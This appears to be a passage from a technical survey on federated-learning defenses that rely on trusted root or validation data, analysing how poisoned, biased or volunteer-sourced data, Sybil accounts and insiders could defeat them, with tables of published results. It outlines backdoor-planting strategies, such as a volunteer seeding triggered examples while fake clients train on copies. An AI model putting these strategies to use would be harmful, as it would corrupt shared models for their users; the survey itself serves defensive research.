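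Comparing models by loss instead of error rate can further reduce the number of planted examples needed to change the server's decision. Suppose the honest model's average loss on clean data is 0.30 and the backdoored model's is 0.33. If the honest model gives the attacker's label a probability of 1 in 10,000, its loss on a planted example is 9.2, while the backdoored model's is close to zero. In a dataset of 300, one planted example is then enough to make the backdoored model score better, whereas it would take three if the server used the error rate. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, although Valadi and colleagues regard classification losses as inherently limited. A server could cap the loss that any one example contributes, but it would then ignore some real differences between very bad models.

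Clean validation data offers little protection against a backdoor because it does not contain the trigger. In the FedVal experiments, about 75 clean examples were enough to stop an attack that Valadi and colleagues call a backdoor, but that attack had no hidden trigger. Malicious clients relabeled pictures of horses as deer, and because the validation dataset contains ordinary horses, the damage was visible in the horse class. The same clean examples would not reveal a backdoor triggered by a hidden pixel pattern. If an attacker plants examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen label, a model with the backdoor scores higher on validation, so the test favors the backdoor instead of merely missing it.

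### The cost of removing a fixed number of clients

ERR, LFR and Zeno discard a fixed number of clients in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. If two of ten clients are malicious and the server removes both, the malicious share falls from 20% to zero. If corrupted validation data leads the server to remove two honest clients instead, the malicious share rises to two out of eight, or 25%.

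If corrupted validation data makes the server reject honest clients, the harm grows with the number it rejects. Valadi and colleagues point out that the number of malicious clients sampled varies by chance from round to round, so the server has to remove more than the average number to be safe. They set LFR to remove 40% of clients. If two of ten clients were malicious and LFR removed four honest ones, the malicious share would rise from a fifth to a third.

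Something similar happened in their tests of multi-Krum, a rule that discards updates far from the others. The rule removed half of all clients each round, though only 10% were malicious. On handwritten characters, with clipped and noisy updates, multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging. They think it removed mostly honest clients, which raised the share of malicious ones among those left.

The malicious share can also understate the harm. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) describes an experiment in which ten honest clients each held images of a single digit. Two Sybils trained on 1s labeled as 7s, and the final model classified 96.2% of 1s as 7s. Only one honest client held real 1s, so only its data opposed the attack. If the validation dataset had contained the same wrong labels, that client's updates would have raised the loss on those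 examples, making the client a likely candidate for removal.

### Comparison with direction-based scoring

The kind of corruption determines which type of defense fails first. The comparison below combines published results with simplified calculations and does not test the defenses directly against each other.

Direction-based scoring usually fails after fewer label flips than an error-rate test does. Late in training, a few wrong labels can dominate the reference update because the model already fits the clean examples, as the root-data threshold showed. In Fung and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without Sybils correctly classified 96.5% of the 1s and 90.2% of the other digits, while the attacked model correctly classified none of the 1s and 88.8% of the other digits. In an error-rate test on a balanced validation dataset of 100 examples, the attacker would need to relabel six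 of the ten 1s as 7s before the attacked model scored higher.

Loss-based tests are similar to direction-based scoring when steps are small, because the fall in validation loss is then roughly the step size γ times the inner product of the client update and the direction that reduces that loss fastest. For updates of equal length, Zeno therefore ranks clients in almost the same order as FLTrust would with the same data, and wrong labels reverse both rankings at about the same corruption rate.

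With backdoor triggers, validation tests tend to fail sooner than similarity tests. An attacker can send an honest update with an extra component that teaches the trigger. In Cao and colleagues' FLTrust, the extra component turns the update away from the reference and lowers its cosine similarity. Zeno's score adds up the improvements on clean and planted examples, so the attacker gets full credit for the honest part, and only the length penalty counts against the extra component.

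The difference is large at the settings Xie and colleagues used, γ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0005. Suppose 1% of the dataset is planted, the trigger direction is at right angles to the honest one, and steps are small. The attacker's update then outscores honest ones under FLTrust only if its extra component is no longer than about 2% of the planted examples' average gradient. Under Zeno, that component can be up to twice as long as the gradient. A higher ρ would narrow the gap but also penalize useful honest updates. FLTrust still gives a larger component some weight, so it limits such a backdoor but may not stop it.

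Direction-based scoring is probably more sensitive than performance-based scoring to a dataset with correct labels but the wrong class proportions, since the missing classes change the reference update for every client. A model that is good at all classes should still perform well on almost any correctly labeled mixture. But performance-based scoring can miss damage confined to a class that the dataset lacks. If the validation dataset above contained no 1s, the unattacked model's lead would fall from about 11 percentage points to 1.4, and two planted examples in 100 would be enough to rank the attacked model higher.

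FedVal reduces this problem by scoring classes separately. Valadi and colleagues recommend about ten examples per class, but with so few, one mislabeled example is about 10% of its class.

Even with a clean, balanced validation dataset, the server can reject honest clients if the clients' own data is very uneven. Fung and colleagues tested this with 10,000 evenly distributed validation examples, ten honest clients holding one digit each, and five Sybils. The server scored each update by its effect on validation accuracy. In all 3,000 rounds, every client except the honest one holding the 1s had a negative score. A rule that rejected negative scores would have excluded nine of the ten honest clients.

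## How much corruption defenses have been shown to tolerate

No published experiment appears to have deliberately poisoned a federated server's root or validation dataset and raised the corruption rate step by step, so the thresholds in the previous two sections are untested calculations. The nearest evidence is one federated experiment with noisy root data, a test of centralized defenses that rely on a small clean dataset, and several federated tests with honest but unrepresentative data. In the centralized test, about 1% poison was enough to disable some defenses. None of this evidence establishes a safe level of corruption for a federated defense.

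### Federated tests with noisy or smaller datasets

The most direct measurement is still Xiao and colleagues' test of BR-DRAG, in which accuracy fell as noise in the root dataset rose to 10%. Deliberate poisoning could do more harm than noise at the same rate, and FLTrust might respond differently to the same images.

Other federated experiments vary the number of trusted examples instead of their quality. Cao and colleagues tried root datasets of 50 to 500 handwritten digits and found that 100 were enough to withstand their attacks. Beyond 100, error rates and backdoor success fell only slightly. In *ByGARS* (2020), the server learns how much weight to give each client from its own dataset, which has 250 examples by default. Against three clients that flipped labels, performance also improved as this dataset grew, then leveled off. The method assumes that the server's data come from the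 same distribution as the training and test data.

*Defending the Edge* (2025) introduces FeRA, a defense that tries to detect backdoored clients using statistics of how their models represent the root examples internally. The Neurotoxin backdoor attack succeeded on 1.35% of triggered inputs when FeRA had 64 root images and on 3.63% when it had 32. FeRA performed about the same with more than 64 images as with 64.

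When an attacker replaces a clean example with a bad one, the server loses good information and gains misleading information. These size tests help separate the two effects. The loss alone seems to matter little, since halving FeRA's root dataset raised the backdoor's success by only about two percentage points. If replacing 1% or 5% of a similar dataset caused serious harm, nearly all of it would have to come from the planted examples.

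The same tests also give providers a reason to keep their datasets small, although a single planted example corrupts 1.6% of a 64-example dataset.

### Centralized defenses with a corrupted base set

The best measurements come from outside federated learning. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defenses for centralized training, where one party gathers all the data and trains the model. Each defense relies on a "base set", a small collection of examples assumed to be clean, much like a federated server's trusted dataset. The paper tested each defense with a clean base set and again with one containing a few poisoned examples.

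- The frequency detector searches a training set for poisoned images by the traces that triggers leave in an image's frequency spectrum.
- MNTD judges whether a finished model contains a backdoor.
- Neural Cleanse and I-BAU remove a backdoor from a finished model. They add a trigger to some base-set images and fine-tune the model on them, so that it forgets the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.
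- MW-Net trains a model on data with many wrong labels and uses the base set to learn which training examples deserve less weight.

MW-Net was tested on training data in which 20% of the examples had random wrong labels. The other four defenses were tested against BadNets, a standard backdoor attack that stamps a pattern on training images and changes their labels.

| Corruption rate | Defense and base set | Measure | Clean base set | Corrupted base set | No defense, or guessing | Benefit kept |
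|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (8 in 1,000) | I-BAU, traffic signs | Backdoor success (lower is better) | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% | 18% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | Frequency detector, small color photographs | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% | None |
| 1% (10 in 1,000) | MNTD, handwritten digits | Detection score (AUC) | 99.92 | 62.78 | 50 | 26% |
| 3% (30 in 1,000) | Neural Cleanse, traffic signs | Backdoor success (lower is better) | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% | 44% |
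| 20% (20 in 100) | MW-Net, small color photographs | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% | 56% |

An AUC of 100 means that the detector separates clean and backdoored models perfectly, and 50 is no better than guessing. The last column, calculated from the reported figures, puts the five results on a common scale by giving the share of each defense's improvement, over no defense or over guessing, that remained under corruption.

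Zeng and colleagues summarize these results as a dramatic deterioration when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned, and Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *SAGE*. It holds only for I-BAU. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse lost more than half its benefit at 3%, and MW-Net lost slightly less than half at 20%. The table also includes only one corrupted setting per defense, so it can't show where each defense starts to fail. I-BAU, for example, might do nearly as badly with four poisoned examples as with eight.

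Han and colleagues also cite a result that shows how poisoning differs from a shortage of clean data. De-Pois, another centralized defense, normally treats 20% of the training data as verified, which would be 10,000 of the 50,000 images in a common photograph dataset. When that share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images, its accuracy falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7, which is far less damage than one bad image in 100 did to the frequency detector.

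### Why some defenses are more sensitive

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two backdoor removers to how many base-set images each uses to unlearn the trigger. I-BAU adds a trigger to fewer images than Neural Cleanse, so a few poisoned examples can more easily overwhelm the corrective ones.

The frequency detector performs much worse than guessing, which suggests that the planted image corrupted what it learned. This kind of detector learns from the base set what clean images look like. Every BadNets image carries the same pattern, so one in the base set may be enough for the detector to accept all the others. MNTD probably fails in a similar way, because it uses the base set to learn how clean models differ from backdoored ones.

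MW-Net kept more than half its benefit when 20 of the 100 labels in its base set were wrong, which made the set as inaccurate as the data it was supposed to correct. This result is a poor guide to how much corruption MW-Net would withstand from an attacker who chose the wrong labels, because random wrong labels largely cancel and usually leave the correct labels a majority in every class. With ten examples in each of ten classes, an attacker could use the same 20 wrong labels to corrupt two classes completely.

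All five tests used ordinary poisoned examples because Zeng and colleagues were studying what happens when such examples enter the base set by mistake. An attacker who designed examples specifically for the base set might need fewer.

### What carries over to federated scoring

MW-Net is the closest of the five to a federated scoring rule. It uses trusted data to weight training examples, much as Zeno and AutoBANT select or weight clients by their effect on validation loss. It is therefore plausible that Zeno and AutoBANT also tolerate some scattered labeling mistakes. This comparison did not test MW-Net against triggers or concentrated wrong labels, so it gives no evidence that either rule would tolerate them.

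Neural Cleanse and I-BAU train the model on the base set, so poison in that set can enter the model directly. The results for these two defenses are therefore more relevant to BR-DRAG, or to FLTrust variants that add the reference update to the average, than to the original FLTrust rule.

The frequency detector fails in a similar way to a validation test whose dataset contains triggered examples with the attacker's label. In both cases, the attacker's pattern counts as correct because it appears in the trusted data. But a federated server repeats its test every round on a changing model, so a small error could add up over hundreds of rounds or shrink as the model learns the trigger. The percentages measured in centralized training don't show which effect would be larger.

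For federated defenses too, performance with clean trusted data is probably a poor guide to performance with corrupted data. I-BAU removed the backdoor more thoroughly than Neural Cleanse when both had a clean base set. When the base sets were poisoned, I-BAU did much worse than Neural Cleanse, even though its base set held only about a quarter as many poisoned examples. Someone who chooses a federated defense only by its published results on clean root data could therefore pick the more fragile one.

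The tests also bear on providers who reuse old training data. For the two backdoor removers, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training set. A random sample of 1,000 images from that set would contain about 50 poisoned ones, well above the 8 and 30 that did the damage in the table. A root dataset drawn from an earlier training stage has the same problem if an attacker reached that stage. (A later section covers how well people and automated tools can clean such a sample.)

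### Root data that are honest but unbalanced

Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust with root data that overrepresented one class. They kept the root dataset at 100 correctly labeled examples, varied the share that came from one class, and spread the rest over the other classes. In each cell below, the first number is FLTrust's error rate without an attack, and the second is its highest error rate under any of the four untargeted attacks they tried, including the adaptive one.

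| Dataset | Balanced | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, spread evenly | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.89 | 0.05 / 0.90 | 0.34 / 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits, spread unevenly | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 |
| Clothing images | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| Small color photographs | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
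| Phone motion sensors | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.48 |
| Tissue slides | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

FLTrust worked well when 40% of the root data came from one class. At 60%, at least one attack defeated it on four of the six datasets, and at 80%, on all six.

In most of these cases, a provider who tested the system only with honest clients would not notice that the defense had stopped working. When 80% of the tissue slides came from one class, the error rate without an attack was only 0.03 higher than with balanced data, but the adaptive attack raised it to 0.89.

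The sudden failure may occur because so few examples remain in the other classes. When 80% of a ten-class root dataset comes from one class, a batch of 32 contains on average less than one example of each other class. Many reference updates would then carry almost no information about some classes, and a malicious update that damaged those classes could still point in roughly the same direction as the reference update. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that the spread of verified clean examples across classes mattered more than their number for their own centralized filter.

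With up to 80% of the root data from one class, the backdoor attack never succeeded on more than 6% of triggered inputs, even on datasets where other attacks had made the model useless. No root example contained the trigger, so the imbalance did not particularly favor updates that taught it. Planting triggers in the root data would favor those updates, so these tests provide very little evidence about backdoors.

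### Root data from a different source

An honest root dataset can differ from clients' data in difficulty as well as class balance. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave their clients the sketches that were hardest for the starting model, while the server's root dataset was a random sample of ordinary ones. FLTrust still suppressed the backdoor, so it can tolerate some difference in difficulty. The mismatch may partly explain why honest clients' average trust scores were only about 0.4.

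A larger mismatch can ruin training. In a test in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning* (2023), training did not produce a useful model when the server's data came from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and the clients held other kinds of images. The paper concludes that the server's data must come from the same kind of source as the clients', though it notes that KMNIST may simply look too different from the clients' images.

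*Defending the Edge* is more optimistic, concluding that public datasets from other domains are good enough. When FeRA used 64 images from CIFAR-100 to protect a model trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded on 3.64% of triggered inputs, compared with 1.35% for matching root data, and accuracy fell from 87.26% to 84.47%. The paper treats this as a severe mismatch, but both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday things, and Han and colleagues describe them as having "broadly similar visual statistics". The result is therefore weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

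The labels in CIFAR-100 do not match CIFAR-10's classes, so FeRA presumably uses only the images. If so, wrong labels in its root dataset would do no harm, although images containing a trigger still might. FLTrust could not use CIFAR-100 this way, because its server must train on root examples labeled with the same classes as the clients' data.

### Why bias is a weak stand-in for poisoning

Nobody chose the direction of the bias in these tests, whereas an attacker would choose poison for its effect on the reference update. Cao and colleagues' adaptive attacker knew the biased reference update and could exploit it, but could not influence it.

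Biased data also lose influence as training goes on. The surplus examples have correct labels, so honest clients' updates fit the model to them and their gradients shrink, while those of mislabeled examples stay large. FLTrust's success when 40% of its trusted examples came from one class therefore does not show that it would work if 4% of them were mislabeled.

An attacker might still bias the dataset deliberately, for example if staff check every label but not the mix of classes. This would be difficult if the dataset started out balanced. To raise one class from 10% to 60% of a root dataset of 100 examples, the attacker would have to replace 50 examples or add 125, and so control at least half of the final dataset. A fixed quota for each class would block the attack. A provider who accepts whatever volunteers send is more vulnerable, particularly if one class is already too common.

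### The missing experiment

The sketch classifier of Perifanis and Pavlidis is a convenient place to measure tolerance directly. One could define FLTrust's tolerance as the corruption rate at which the backdoor's success with three malicious clients climbs from 1.8%, its level with clean root data, back to the 21.9% of plain averaging. Their label-flipping test supplies a similar pair of endpoints, 12.6% and 0.8%. The quick check of trust scores suggested earlier would need several additions:

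- **Rates.** Plant between 1 and 200 bad images in the root dataset of 1,000, for instance at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and include a clean dataset for comparison.
- **Kinds of poison.** At each rate, compare random wrong labels, wrong labels concentrated in one class, triggered images with the attacker's label, and surplus correct images from one class. A control run should remove the same number of clean images and plant nothing.
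- **Malicious clients.** Run each case with clients that hold copies of the planted images and with clients that know nothing about them. The difference would show how much the attacker gains by coordinating the two.
- **Aggregation rules.** Compare plain averaging, FLTrust, Zeno and FedVal on the same poisoned data.
- **Measurements.** Record every client's score and weight in every round, the length of the reference update, accuracy for each class and backdoor success.

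Five repeats with different planted images would be a sensible minimum, because the outcome at the lowest rate depends on a single image. Eight rates, four kinds of poison, two kinds of malicious client, four rules and five repeats come to 1,280 runs. If every rule ran as fast as FLTrust, at about 12 seconds a run, these would take a little over four hours, not counting the control runs.

The sketch system's results would have limited application elsewhere because federated training changes only the last layer, which holds 1.32% of the network's parameters, and starts from an already accurate model. A second version should train a whole network from random parameters, as Cao and colleagues did with 100 root examples. The final accuracy test should also use new images, because the starting model was trained on about 80% of the images in Perifanis and Pavlidis's evaluation set.

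Even then, the measured tolerance would apply only to the kinds of poison tested. A further round of tests should let the attacker choose which images to plant by trying candidates against the defense, and let the malicious clients adapt their updates to the resulting reference. A considerably lower corruption rate might then defeat the defense.

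## Collecting from volunteers and staff: fake accounts, self-selection and insiders

A provider can build its trusted dataset by asking users for examples. Xiao and colleagues list this as one possible source, provided that users give explicit consent and someone checks the samples by hand. Employees are easier to identify than volunteers, but they represent a narrower population, and some can change the dataset after collection ends.

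### Who can insert data in an opt-in collection

Take a photo app whose maker asks users for labeled pictures. The collection has five steps:

1. Invitation. The provider invites all users or a sample of them. Anyone who opens an account in time may receive an invitation, and an employee who controls the list can add accounts to it.
2. Consent. Users decide whether to take part. No data moves yet, but most honest users may ignore the request while an attacker accepts with every account.
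3. Upload. The account holder chooses the pictures. Someone who has stolen the account or infected the phone can choose them instead, and a modified app can send pictures that the phone never took.
4. Labeling. Contributors label their own pictures, or employees and contractors do it for them. Whoever does the labeling can enter wrong labels.
5. Storage. Administrators, engineers with write access and anyone using their passwords can add, replace or relabel examples, including ones that have already passed a check.

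Screening volunteers does nothing about the storage step, or about labeling by staff.

### Fake accounts

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a person or machine, from the identities it presents over a network. A system that has access only to identities can't determine whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one.

Douceur considers peer-to-peer networks that have no central authority. In such a network, two identities can prove that they are separate only by doing something that one entity could not do alone, such as storing a large amount of data or solving two computational puzzles within a time limit. He proves four limits on this approach:

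- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone can pass the test, a powerful server may pass as hundreds of phones.
- The tests must reach all identities at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same hardware for one identity after another, without limit.
- If q accepted identities are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who holds q identities can admit any number of others. A scheme in which users invite their friends has this weakness.
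- If the honest participants do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain several identities. The number is the count of honest participants divided by q, rounded down.

Fake identities also reduce the share of malicious people that a system can tolerate. Douceur estimates that a system that tolerates a fraction φ of malicious identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of malicious entities if each can present g identities. If a root dataset could tolerate 1% malicious accounts and each attacker could run ten, it would tolerate only about one malicious person in 1,000.

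Federated learning has a central server, so its operator can act as the authority that Douceur's networks lack. This works only if the operator ties each account to one person, which an email address does not do. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely. It adds that, in practice, someone must check identities manually or in person, and the authority must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

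An attacker may need only a few fake clients. In an experiment by Fung and colleagues, two Sybils made the model read nearly all 1s as 7s, and one alone made it misread 35.9% of them. Fung and colleagues also assume that the attacker can get past account verification, either by creating accounts or by taking over honest ones. Taking over honest accounts defeats an identity check done only at sign-up.

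### Why opting in concentrates attackers

Even without fake accounts, the share of malicious users can be much higher among volunteers than in the user population they come from. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 users are malicious, and that every malicious user volunteers but only 1% of honest users do. The volunteers are then 100 malicious users and 99 honest ones, so about half are malicious.

In general, let π be the malicious share of users, a the share of malicious users who volunteer and h the share of honest users who do. The malicious share of volunteers is

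πa / (πa + (1 − π)h)

The ratio of malicious to honest people rises by a factor of a/h, which is 100 in this example. The next table keeps a at 100% and varies the other two quantities. All the percentages are illustrative assumptions.

| Honest users who volunteer | 1% of users malicious | 0.1% malicious | 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
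| 20% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The malicious share of volunteers equals the corruption rate only if everyone contributes the same number of examples and every malicious contribution is bad. One malicious user in 10,000 could produce a corruption rate of about 1% by contributing 100 times as many examples as each of the others, all of them bad. In the earlier calculations, a 1% rate was enough to reverse some rankings late in training.

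A provider can estimate its exposure from its own records. If a fraction π of invited users are malicious and a fraction r of all invited users accept, the malicious share of volunteers can't exceed π/r on average, so a lower response rate raises this limit. A provider that believes one user in 1,000 is malicious and gets a 2% response should allow for up to 5% malicious volunteers.

### What random invitations change

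Inviting users at random does not change this ratio. If the app's maker invites 1,000 of the 10,000 users, it will reach about ten malicious users and 990 honest ones. About ten from each group will accept, so half the volunteers will again be malicious.

Random invitations keep out fake accounts created to join the collection, as long as the provider invites only accounts that existed before the announcement. With an open call, the attacker could add 1,000 new accounts to the original 100, and its accounts would then make up 92% of the volunteers.

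They also make it less likely that a small attacker gets in. If the provider sends 10,000 invitations among a million users, someone with ten accounts has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one. The expected malicious share is about the same as in an open call, but about nine collections out of ten contain no malicious contributor. This helps less if the provider refreshes its dataset often, because each new draw gives the attacker another chance.

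### One attacker on both sides

Careless volunteers add noise that partly cancels out in the reference update, and no malicious clients are set up to exploit their mistakes. An attacker who volunteers can submit examples that all shift the reference update in one direction, then use training clients to send updates in the same direction.

The attacker first uploads, for example, pictures that carry a trigger and the wrong label. Once training begins, the attacker's other accounts train on copies of those pictures so that their updates score well against the poisoned trusted dataset.

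This attack requires little inside knowledge. Unlike the adaptive attacker tested by Cao and colleagues, a malicious volunteer does not need to know the reference update, because the volunteer supplied some of the data used to compute it. The provider may reject some of the uploads, but if they all contain the same trigger, the attacker doesn't need to know which ones were accepted.

A provider could bar people who contribute to the trusted dataset from training, but this stops only attackers with a single account. Someone with 100 accounts can use half to contribute and half to train, and if the provider assigned the roles at random, the accounts would be split in much the same way. The rule also excludes honest contributors from training.

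A defense that doesn't use trusted data might help more. FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, gives less weight to clients that repeatedly send similar updates. It assumes that Sybils share an objective while honest clients' data differ. Clients trained on copies of the same planted pictures would probably send similar updates, so FoolsGold might reduce their weight even when the root dataset favored them. This combination appears to be untested, and an attacker could try to make the updates look different.

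### Safeguards and their costs

None of the usual safeguards stops every kind of malicious volunteer, and most of them also exclude some honest users.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Using accounts opened for the collection | Leaves out new users | Accounts prepared early, bought or stolen |
| Device attestation | Running many accounts on one machine | Leaves out unsupported devices | Someone with many phones |
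| Identity check | Running many accounts as one person | Manual work, sensitive records, honest dropouts | Accomplices and stolen identities |
| Cap per contributor | Flooding the dataset from one account | Requires more contributors | Many accounts that each reach the cap |
| Invited users only | Joining after the announcement | A smaller collection | Malicious users who already had accounts |
| Payment | Dominating a small group of volunteers | Money, and a motive to open extra accounts | Attackers, who would have accepted anyway |
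| Second labeler | Entering wrong labels | Extra work and less privacy | Harmful examples with correct labels |

Device attestation uses a key built into the hardware to show that a genuine device is taking part. Douceur points out that such schemes still depend on a trusted agency, in this case whoever issues the keys. He also warns that an unrelated technical change can weaken an indirect identity check, as when a privacy feature in IPv6, the newer internet address system, undermined a network that relied on addresses to tell its members apart.

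A cap on uploads per account stops an attacker from gaining influence by uploading more pictures from each account, but not by creating more accounts. If the 99 honest volunteers in the earlier example upload five pictures each and the 100 malicious ones upload 50 each, 91% of the pictures come from malicious accounts. A cap of five reduces this to 50%, the malicious share of the accounts.

How much an identity check helps depends on how many people are behind the malicious accounts. Suppose there are 100 honest volunteers and 100 malicious accounts, and the check drives away half the honest volunteers. If one person runs all the malicious accounts and can pass the check only five times, with the help of accomplices or stolen documents, the malicious share falls from 50% to 9%. It would fall to 5% if no honest volunteers left. But if the malicious accounts belong to 100 different people who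 are willing to show their documents, the check removes none of them and the malicious share rises to 67%.

The two safeguards therefore work best together. If an attacker has five identities and each contributor can submit only one picture, the attacker controls 0.5% of a root dataset of 1,000 pictures. However, the provider needs 1,000 contributors to fill that dataset, and if all five malicious pictures are in one of ten equal classes, they make up 5% of that class. Assigning each contributor a class at random would usually spread them across classes with little extra work.

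Payment helps by getting more honest users to volunteer. If it raised the share of honest users who volunteer from 1% to 5%, the malicious share of volunteers would fall from 50% to 17%, as long as the money didn't attract more fake accounts. Payment details can also serve as a weak identity check.

A second labeler who can't see the first label would notice a picture of a cat labeled "donut", whether or not it carried a trigger. The attacker could instead put the trigger on real donuts, which would leave nothing to correct, but this is probably weaker poison because the model already classifies real donuts well. In next-word prediction, a second labeler has much less to offer. The correct answer is whatever word the user typed next, and nobody else can say that it was wrong. (A later section covers tests that look for poisoned examples after collection.)

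### Handing samples to a secure enclave

Some users may refuse to volunteer because they don't want the provider to see their data. A secure enclave can address this concern. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents are hidden from the rest of the machine and from its administrator.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense called DiverseFL, which uses an enclave on the server. Before training, every client sends the enclave a small random sample of its data, 1% to 3% in the experiments. In each round, the enclave trains the current model on each client's sample separately, which gives every client its own reference update. The server accepts a client's update if its inner product with that client's reference is positive and its length is between half and twice the reference's length.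 It then averages the accepted updates with equal weight.

This approach suits clients whose data differ greatly. In a test with handwritten digits, 23 clients held different classes and five of them trained on wrong labels. Prakash and colleagues plotted the inner products of ten honest clients and three faulty ones over 1,000 rounds. The honest clients' inner products were positive in every round, and the faulty clients' were positive in at most three rounds. The computing load is moderate. When clients sent 3% of their data, one enclave could keep up with 38 to 105 clients, depending on the model and dataset.

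The faulty clients' samples presumably had correct labels, since their reference updates would otherwise have matched their bad client updates. A malicious client, however, can send the enclave a sample that matches its attack. If it sends 1s labeled as 7s and trains on the same data, it will probably pass the test in nearly every round.

A bad sample does less harm in DiverseFL than in FLTrust, because it affects only the test of the client that sent it and cannot exclude honest clients. However, each sybil can supply a bad sample. The sample also determines the length limit, and DiverseFL, unlike FLTrust, does not rescale accepted updates to a common length. A malicious client could therefore send inputs with unusually large values to produce a long reference update and get a correspondingly long malicious update accepted. The enclave could block the simplest version of this attack by rejecting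 inputs outside the normal range.

The inner product only has to be positive, so even a client with a clean sample can submit an update that points almost entirely in a direction the sample doesn't cover, such as the response to a trigger, and is nearly twice as long as the reference.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that experts examine the samples before training, for example at a public health institute that coordinates a group of hospitals. This conflicts with their promise that nobody outside the enclave sees the data. They also suggest checking labels with a small pre-trained model inside the enclave, which would preserve privacy but make the result depend on the data used to train that model. A later version of the paper, *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, describes the misbehaving clients as faulty, which fits the design better because a client with a software bug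 has no reason to prepare a matching sample.

### What attestation proves

Remote attestation lets a volunteer confirm from a distance that a genuine enclave is running the expected program. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), the enclave's report typically includes a hash of the running code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does) and a signature made with a key that the hardware manufacturer endorses. The report doesn't help the provider check whether the volunteer's pictures are real or correctly labeled.

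Clients can also attest to the server. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system in which protected hardware on each client records how the training program runs. The client makes the loaded dataset read-only before training, and the server rejects updates if the record shows that someone changed the data or diverted the program.

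This verifies that the data stayed the same after loading, but not that it was trustworthy to begin with. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who breaks into the device's software, and they say that Sentinel does not directly defend against physical attacks, including those on sensors and inputs. A malicious volunteer owns the device and can point its camera at a staged scene or mislabel the pictures before the program loads them.

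### Employees and contractors

Collecting data from employees avoids much of the Sybil problem because the employer has already checked who they are and pays each one once. The provider can also assign the work instead of asking for volunteers, which avoids self-selection. If one employee in 1,000 is disloyal and the provider chooses contributors at random, the expected corruption rate is at most 0.1%. If the provider asks for volunteers, and all the disloyal employees but only 5% of the others accept, this upper limit rises to about 2%.

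Using more contributors makes it more likely that at least one is disloyal, but reduces the share of the dataset each one controls. Suppose the provider needs 100 examples. If 100 randomly chosen employees supply one each, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is disloyal, but that person controls only 1% of the dataset. If ten employees supply ten each, the chance falls to about 1%, but a disloyal employee would control 10%. More contributors are better if the defense can tolerate one bad example, and fewer may be better if it can't.

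These figures leave out the people who manage the dataset. An administrator with write access can change any number of examples, regardless of any cap on contributions. Requiring a second person to approve every change would help, as would dividing collection, labeling and storage among different people. A disloyal employee can also tell outsiders which examples to copy on their training clients.

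Cao and colleagues claim that Google's employees create root data by typing with Gboard, but they cite only *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), a blog post by Google researchers that introduces a way to train a shared model while the data stays on users' phones. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), Google's paper on the keyboard's search suggestions, also describes training on users' devices. Neither description confirms that Google collects a root dataset from its staff, or that Gboard uses a defense like FLTrust, so the claim is weak evidence that staff data works in a deployed system.

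Gboard had over a billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning*, and no company's staff could represent a population that large. Employees may share a few languages, a level of education and a professional vocabulary. Honest users who write differently from them could then get low trust scores.

A representative sample may not fully solve this. Prakash and colleagues gave FLTrust a random 1% of all the training data as its root dataset, and it was still less accurate than DiverseFL when each client held only a few classes. They attribute this to the difference between each client's data and the root data. But like Xiao and colleagues, they appear to have tested a version that projects client updates onto the reference update, so the comparison may understate the original FLTrust's accuracy.

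A provider can widen the population by hiring contractors who speak particular languages or live in particular places. But it often knows less about them than about its own staff, and if an agency supplies them, the provider relies on the agency to check identities. One person working under several names at an agency would also be a Sybil, and would defeat a second-labeler check whenever two of those names received the same example.

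## Using public or web-sourced data: poisoned datasets and split-view attacks

A provider that can't collect suitable examples from users or staff may turn to a public proxy, a dataset that stands in for data from the clients' own population. Public data is cheap and quick to obtain, but strangers created it and some of them may still be able to change it. A malicious client that knows which public examples the server uses can also download them and compute the reference update. Cao and colleagues assumed that their adaptive attacker knew this update.

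### Three ways poison gets in

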